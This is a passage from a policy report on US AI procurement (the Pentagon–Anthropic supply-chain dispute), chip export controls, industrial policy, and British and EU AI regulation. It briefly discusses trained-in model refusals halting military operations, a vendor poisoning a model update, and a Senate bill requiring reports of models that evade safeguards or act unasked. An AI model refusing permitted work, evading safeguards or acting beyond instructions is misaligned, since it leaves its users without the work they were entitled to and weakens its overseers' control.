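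The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then gave unrebutted evidence that it has no access to a model after delivery. The Pentagon's lawyers then argued instead that the company might poison a future update. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that they couldn't trust Anthropic.

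The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1.

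Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Katsas also cited Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an operation fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

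The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Hegseth tied the designation to that term in his ultimatum, which supports the court's reading. But Michael's memo supports Judge Lin's reading, because in it he also held Anthropic's dealings with the press against the company.

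The majority has a point about the danger even without remote access, because training can leave a model inclined to refuse certain requests, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed. But any commercial model might do this, and the Pentagon can test for it before deploying one. Calling such limits sabotage is also a stretch, because sabotage is usually hidden and these limits are written into the contract. The majority evidently thought the 2018 law was broad enough to cover them anyway.

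| Measure against Anthropic | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Michael could therefore say on September 3, a week after Lin ruled for Anthropic, that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the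 full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

### Replacing Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the armed forces to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory ordered its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report back by August 1 and finish removing them by September 1, according to Breaking Defense (2026). That was almost a month before the department-wide deadline. The Air Force reversed the order about a month after issuing it.

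As of September 11, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Yet other officials had wanted more of the company's technology. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly started using it. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

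Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the AI startup Reflection. They agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

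### The terms in NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position policy for all suppliers. It doesn't name any company, but experts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Anthropic dispute had clearly shaped it.

One term requires agencies to write contracts so that, without approval, no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they rely on. This is sensible, since people planning a military operation want the model to behave as it did when they tested it. A supplier that installs a model on the government's own computers can meet the requirement fairly easily, and Anthropic seems to have done so already. It is harder for a company that runs the model in its own data centers, because such companies usually stop misuse by cutting off the customer. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw might also need permission to fix it.

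The other term requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, although Breaking Defense reports that agencies can grant limited waivers for pressing needs. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that agencies may end these contracts "for default or for convenience". The government can usually end a contract for convenience whenever it likes, and it pays for the work already done. If it ends one for default, meaning that the contractor failed to perform, it may charge the contractor for the cost of a replacement, and the failure can count against the contractor when it bids for other work.

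"Pattern of conduct" is vaguer than breach of contract, and it might cover hard bargaining or a critical essay by a company's chief executive. Lin's ruling suggests that punishing a company for such an essay would be illegal, but the company would have to go to court to settle the question.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

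The 2023 version allows such weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation.

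Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the update is either late or not public. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach. Trump also wants Hegseth to review the directive every year.

The rewrite of the directive matters for the companies that accepted "lawful operational use". The directive is department policy, so Hegseth can loosen it without asking Congress. Its safeguards were never in the law, so a supplier can't rely on the word "lawful" to keep its model out of autonomous weapons. A supplier that wants to keep those safeguards if the directive changes needs them in its own contract, which is roughly what Anthropic was asking for.

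### Should a company be able to refuse?

Supporters of state authority argue that voters can remove a president who misuses force and Congress can cut off funding, but nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says a company can criticize the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

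Company limits also create a practical problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander facing a missile attack can't wait for a vendor to answer. With several suppliers, officers would also have to remember which rules applied to each model.

Anthropic replies that it never asked to run military operations. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A seller who turns down a job has no veto if the buyer can hire someone else, but in February the Pentagon could not easily do so because it had no other language model ready for Maven. The state's argument was strongest then and has weakened as the eight other companies have become suppliers.

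The best argument for letting companies set limits is that they know where their models fail. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. This is a good reason to listen to Anthropic about autonomous weapons, but it also implies that the company should drop its limit on them once a model is reliable enough.

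The Pentagon can answer that it tests models for its own tasks before using them, while Anthropic doesn't see how the military uses Claude. Neither has all the relevant information, since Anthropic knows how the model behaves in general and the Pentagon knows what the mission demands.

An AI company's expertise is a much weaker justification for the limit on surveillance. Whether the government should be able to compile profiles of its citizens is a question about rights, on which the company has no special authority. The democratic solution would be for Congress to update the law. Until it does, a company can refuse on grounds of conscience, as Google did over Project Maven.

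Even Anthropic's supporters mostly accept that the Pentagon may take its business elsewhere. Former security officials said this in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, and Lin agreed. But they object to the Pentagon also punishing the company. In a letter reported in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), former CIA director Michael Hayden and others called the use of the supply chain risk designation against an American company "a profound departure from its intended purpose".

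Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but the company told Lin that the government's full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion. Anthropic had an incentive to make that estimate large. If it is even roughly right, the government can threaten a supplier with losses many times greater than the value of the contract in dispute. Few companies would hold out for long under that threat, even if they were right about the model.

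### The Senate bill

In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent's report on the 18-page bill says it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write rules requiring them to report

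- their security practices, and who has access to model weights and training,
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorized access,
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for.

Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious flaws or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

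The bill would give the Pentagon much of what the maker knows about a model's failures without giving the maker a say in how the military uses the model. That would help with Anthropic's worry about unreliable weapons if officials act on the warnings. It would do little about surveillance, because that disagreement is over what the government should be allowed to do with a model that works perfectly. Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

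## Which industrial policy tools are governments using on AI?

Governments can influence AI companies by giving them money, owning part of them, or controlling things they need, such as chips, land and export licenses. The United States does all three, and its control over chips has mattered most so far. Many of these tools come with conditions about trade or espionage, but hardly any require a company to make its AI safer.

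### Public money and private money

The largest AI companies don't need much from the taxpayer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. That total overstates their investment in AI because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. But their budgets for a single year are also far larger than what governments offer. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026.

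| Public program | Size | Days the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| US grants for chip factories (2022 law) | $39 billion | 19 |
| US purchase of Intel shares (2025) | $8.9 billion | 4 |
| Third phase of China's national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion | 23 |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion, about $23 billion | 11 |
| British public computing plan (2025) | £2 billion, about $2.7 billion | Just over 1 |

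These programs spread their money over several years, so the real gap is wider. Grants can sway a struggling chipmaker or a university that can't afford its own computers, but they won't persuade Microsoft to do anything it dislikes. Governments have more leverage over the largest companies when they can withhold something money can't buy, such as permission to export a chip or build on federal land.

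### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets performance limits, and exporters need a license for chips that exceed them. The main measure, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that is now at least a generation old, scores about 15,800. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

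Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security refused licenses to sell H200s to China by default. On January 13 it began judging each application separately (Mayer Brown, 2026). The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The usual argument for such sales is that Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to help Chinese chipmakers improve.

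Chinese companies could also get around the controls without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in a data center in, say, Malaysia and using them over the internet. The Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

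"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Running at full theoretical speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's old reporting rule. So Chinese companies can still rent enough for research and modest services, but not enough at one site to train a frontier model. Data centers networked to work as a unit count as one site, but a company might try to rent small amounts from many unconnected ones.

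The rule also requires licenses for exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Most American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future restrictions. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

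The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. That is a strange way for a department to announce its own regulation, and it suggests that the White House didn't want to leave the subject to Commerce.

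The November rule also formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from Biden's last days in office that the Trump administration had never enforced. This removed an export category for the weights of certain AI models. The removal may matter less than it seems, since Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June without enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

### A worked example: selling an H200 to China

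The license for H200s is the clearest American case of a company getting something valuable from the government in return for meeting conditions that somebody checks. Nvidia gets permission to sell the chips rather than a subsidy, and that permission was worth $2.4 billion in sales in one quarter.

The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify for a case-by-case review, the exporter must

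- show that American customers won't wait longer for their own chips, and that the order won't take factory capacity away from them,
- send China and Macau no more than half as many of the product as it has shipped to customers in the United States,
- certify that the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely,
- name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places,
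- have an independent laboratory test every shipment.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch. It checks that the chips are no faster than the exporter claimed, so that Nvidia can't sell a better model as an H200. The bureau and other agencies then decide on the license, and the bureau can verify the exporter's claims by any method it chooses.

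These conditions are sensible checks on the chips but much weaker checks on what happens after delivery. The exporter vouches for the conduct of a company in another country, and an American laboratory can't see who logs in to a data center in Shenzhen. The conditions also don't address AI safety in the ordinary sense, since a buyer could meet all of them and still train a model that helps people make pathogens.

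A real safety condition could use the same structure. For example, a lease of federal land for a data center could require any developer that trains a frontier model there to let CAISI test the model before release and to report stolen weights within 72 hours. The agency that owns the land could end the lease if the company broke the agreement. Companies that refused these terms could still build on private land, so the government would get safety work in exchange for the lease without requiring it of everyone.

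### Licensed sales

Few licensed chips have reached Chinese data centers. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). American licenses reportedly allowed each approved company up to 100,000, though most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

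On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China had restricted imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland.

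Those figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had covered 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 sells for about $30,000. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips, which fits reports that several Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 each. So either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

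In either case, Beijing has lately done more than Washington to keep legal H200s out of Chinese data centers. That counts against the view that China is desperate for American chips, and also against the view that selling them would keep China dependent.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, or roughly ten times as many as Nvidia's licensed sales would account for. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, but even if it is several times too high, China has obtained more restricted chips illegally than legally.

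Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, so the chips may change hands several times before anyone uses them.

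Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting top-end chips to China. Huang said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's staff look inside some unopened boxes during a site visit. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Press coverage focused on Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang told the senators he didn't believe she was an intelligence asset, and Beijing has called the allegation baseless. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

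Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public when he said there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. That defense shows the problem with basing a rule on what the seller knows, because a company that asks fewer questions will know less.

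Huang promoted Fleet Intelligence, a technical fix that helps Nvidia identify where its chips are. It would be much cheaper than sending inspectors if it works on chips whose owners are trying to hide them, but nobody has published a test of whether it does.

The senators also blamed the government. Warren wanted to know "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

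### Have the controls slowed China?

Both sides of this argument cite how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. On December 3, 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

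Critics of the controls say that a three-month lag after four years of restrictions is a failure. Supporters reply that China might have caught up or pulled ahead without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave supporters some backing in 2024 when he said that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

The lag alone doesn't show how well export controls work, because many other things affect it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it can pay for. A Chinese developer working under export controls has therefore overtaken the best American open models, and a developer can trail the frontier for reasons unrelated to those controls.

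Following is also easier than leading, because a developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computing than discovering the same abilities from scratch. This would keep the lag short even if chip shortages prevented Chinese companies from taking the lead. Comparisons of public models leave out any models American companies haven't released, so the true gap at the frontier may be larger.

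Chinese developers could get around the controls that produced this lag by using smuggled chips and renting others abroad, so their progress is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. The months after February 17 should be a better test, if officials enforce the remote-access rule. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and running them in data centers abroad.

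A chip shortage may also limit how widely China can deploy AI, even if it isn't apparent in the quality of the country's best model. Serving hundreds of millions of users and running large numbers of agents both require chips, and a developer can top a benchmark without having enough for either. Chinese companies' growing demand for computing power is consistent with such a limit, though demand is growing everywhere.

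The controls have probably slowed China somewhat by making computing scarcer and more expensive, but nobody can say by how much. Even if they caused all of China's lag of three to seven months, that gives American companies and regulators little time to solve a safety problem before similar abilities appear in models that anyone can download.

### Government shareholdings

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It used money it had already promised Intel, mostly as grants under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, so Intel gave up shares for money it had expected to get for free. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. It can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The deal had no AI safety terms, which is reasonable for a chipmaker.

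Public stakes in AI developers would raise harder questions. In June 2026 Trump said a plan to give the public shares in AI companies "could be a beautiful thing". OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). In July OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, and the government might seek the same share of other developers. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Nobody has identified a clear legal way to carry out either plan, and a deal may need an act of Congress.

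A 5% stake would give the government little control, but it would give officials a financial reason to want the company to grow. They might be more reluctant to delay a dangerous model, since a delay could reduce the value of the stake by billions. The government would also own part of some companies while regulating their competitors.

A "golden share" gives its holder specific powers instead of a claim on profits. US Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and officials can use it to veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A golden share that let the government block the release of a model would be far more useful for safety than 5% of the ordinary shares, but also easier to abuse. No one appears to have proposed one for an AI company.

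### Subsidies and tariffs for chipmaking

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories and gave their owners a 25% tax credit on their investment, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. TSMC won grants of up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. As of March 2025, it planned to invest $165 billion there. The grants would cover about 4% of that, and the tax credit is worth much more.

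As a security condition, a company that accepts a grant may not significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant if it does. The condition works because violations are hard to hide, since a factory is large, stays in one place and takes years to build. An inspector would find it much harder to detect a secret AI training run.

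On January 14, 2026, the day after the bureau released its H200 policy, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. He exempted chips for American data centers, which would otherwise have paid most of the tariff. This is the most important tariff on AI chips, and its purpose differs from the usual one of helping domestic factories by making imports more expensive.

The tariff applies to H200s bound for China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the license rules require tests in the United States, so the chips pass through American customs on the way. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the testing requirement. If the government applied the tariff to the full sale price, it collected about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales. The revenue gives the Treasury a reason to favor sales that the security agencies might prefer to stop.

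### Land, permits and electricity

Large AI data centers can use as much electricity as a city, and companies can wait years for environmental reviews and grid connections. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data center projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He also told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer federal land. The next day the Energy Department announced four sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee.

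This costs the government very little and saves companies time, which they value more than money, so it would be an obvious place to ask for something in return. Biden tried to do so in his January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which would have required companies that leased federal sites to meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. Trump revoked it in the same July order, before it was clear whether companies would accept those terms.

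Britain uses similar tools in its "AI Growth Zones", where data centers get help with planning permission and power. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. That condition is meant to help Chinese chipmakers.

### Public computers and research

Governments also buy computing power for researchers who can't outbid companies like Microsoft. The American program for universities, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 and relies partly on donations from companies. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a larger project, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A month later Trump started the Genesis Mission, which is supposed to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and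 data for AI research.

China spends more through investment funds than through grants. The third phase of its national chip fund has 344 billion yuan, and in early 2025 it helped create an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Chinese cities also give small companies vouchers to rent computing power. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers that received any state money could no longer use foreign AI chips. China was therefore attaching a security condition to public support two months before Washington offered to sell it the H200 chip.

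The European Union has chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with support for startups and researchers. It also plans up to five much larger "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and private investors would help pay for them. All five together would have fewer chips than SemiAnalysis thinks have leaked into China. Europeans could use the gigafactories to train respectable models, but the facilities wouldn't put the EU at the frontier.

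Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has about 5,400 chips. The government wants to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and it gives AISI priority access to public machines. Of all the programs here, this one has the most direct connection to safety, because testers can't examine a large model properly without a lot of computing. Other governments could usefully copy it for a few hundred million dollars, a sum too small to affect the race to build the models.

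### Selling American AI to allies

In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI exports. Groups of American companies assemble packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government supports the groups it selects with diplomacy and loans. The aim is to have other countries build on American technology before China can offer them an alternative.

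Each package must include measures to keep its models and systems secure. The Commerce Department also approved chip sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. Like those of the H200 license, these conditions mainly restrict who can access the hardware, and they leave model safety to the companies.

The November rule on remote access reflects two conflicting concerns. Officials want Malaysia and Brazil to buy American chips, but they don't trust buyers there to keep the chips away from China. Exempting most American companies eases the problem, since American cloud companies can still build in Malaysia with less trouble than Malaysian ones. Governments that hoped to own their AI infrastructure may find this less attractive than they were led to expect.

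### Competition law and safety agreements

Governments can also hinder safety by accident. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are strictest about deals to fix prices or limit output. An agreement among AI companies to delay their next models could closely resemble a deal to limit output, even if every company signed it because it feared the models.

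Other kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Courts generally weigh the benefits and harms of common technical standards case by case. So companies can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw and agree on how to test for it. The legal risk rises sharply once they discuss when to release a product.

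On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need more than public statements to win, because companies can say similar things without having agreed to. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to keep executives from meeting with their rivals.

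Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since a safety exemption could also protect rich companies that want to keep a competitor out of the market.

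Antitrust guidance tells companies what federal officials will tolerate, but customers can still sue and, if they win, collect three times their losses. Only a law can fully protect companies from such suits. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It would suit shared security work better than a pause in AI development, which no court has considered under that law.

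## How do Britain, the European Union and China combine AI safety with security policy?

A company can release a frontier model in Britain without asking the government. In the European Union it needs no permission either, but it has legal safety duties, and the European Commission can fine it or take the model off the market if it breaks them. In mainland China, officials must approve the model before the public can use it.

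### Britain: expert testers with no legal powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, at a conference of defense and foreign ministers in Munich. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech".

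Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The taskforce that became the institute had the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser on its advisory board, which supports Hogarth's claim. But with the renaming, the institute gained a new team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and began working more closely with the defense ministry's science laboratory. It also kept working openly on loss of control.

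The AI Security Institute's main link to the intelligence services is the National Cyber Security Centre. The government hasn't said how much secret information the two bodies share, or which test results stay classified.

AISI is better funded than its American counterpart, CAISI. The science department, DSIT, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26, about nine times CAISI's budget in mid-2025, and £60 million in each of the next four years. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported a further package that includes £120 million for the institute, but did not say what period it covers. If all of that is new money for the same four years, it would raise the yearly budget by half.

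AISI's weak point is its access to models. It had tested more than 30 by April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and every developer could have refused. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). GPT-5.6 spent only 12 days with selected partners before its general release, so AISI could lose most of its time with a model if a similar gap came at the wrong moment.

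AISI can tell a developer and warn ministers that a model is too dangerous to release, but the developer can still release it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among ten gaps in the British framework. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, also found no right of access to models, no duty to report incidents and too few controls on what companies do with models before release. It suggests that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks.

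The events of September weaken the case for leaving AISI without powers, because years of good relations didn't protect its access. The case is that developers may speak more freely to a research partner than to a regulator, and that nearly all the models AISI wants to see are foreign. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But it might also leave an American company with contradictory instructions from two governments, and the company would probably obey the American one.

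So far the British government has mostly made requests. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) said the government would explore covering loss of control over AI under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and look at how organizations could report near misses. The bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It is aimed at hospitals, energy companies, data centers and IT suppliers, so unless ministers widen it, the duties would fall mainly on the victims of a runaway AI agent rather than on its developer.

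Prime Minister Andy Burnham used stronger language on November 30. He quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI, but it is too steep to dismiss.

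Burnham set up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and he proposed four international "guardrails", including independent checks on developers. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he "asked" companies to be transparent. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that some people in the labs wanted governments to intervene. He didn't say how he would obtain the redacted evidence, and no British law on frontier AI would help him get it.

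### The European Union: a regulator without an intelligence service

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a law that covered their armed forces and intelligence agencies would have faced strong resistance and probably a court challenge.

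The exclusion depends on what a system is for, regardless of who builds or runs it. A private company that makes drone guidance software only for an army is outside the Act. If it also sells the software to the police, the Act applies to that use, because policing is not excluded. The exclusion covers finished systems but not the general-purpose models inside them. The French developer Mistral, for example, supplies France's armed forces, but the models it sells publicly must still meet the Act's rules for models.

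Those rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's old order. Its developer must

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will,
- test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds,
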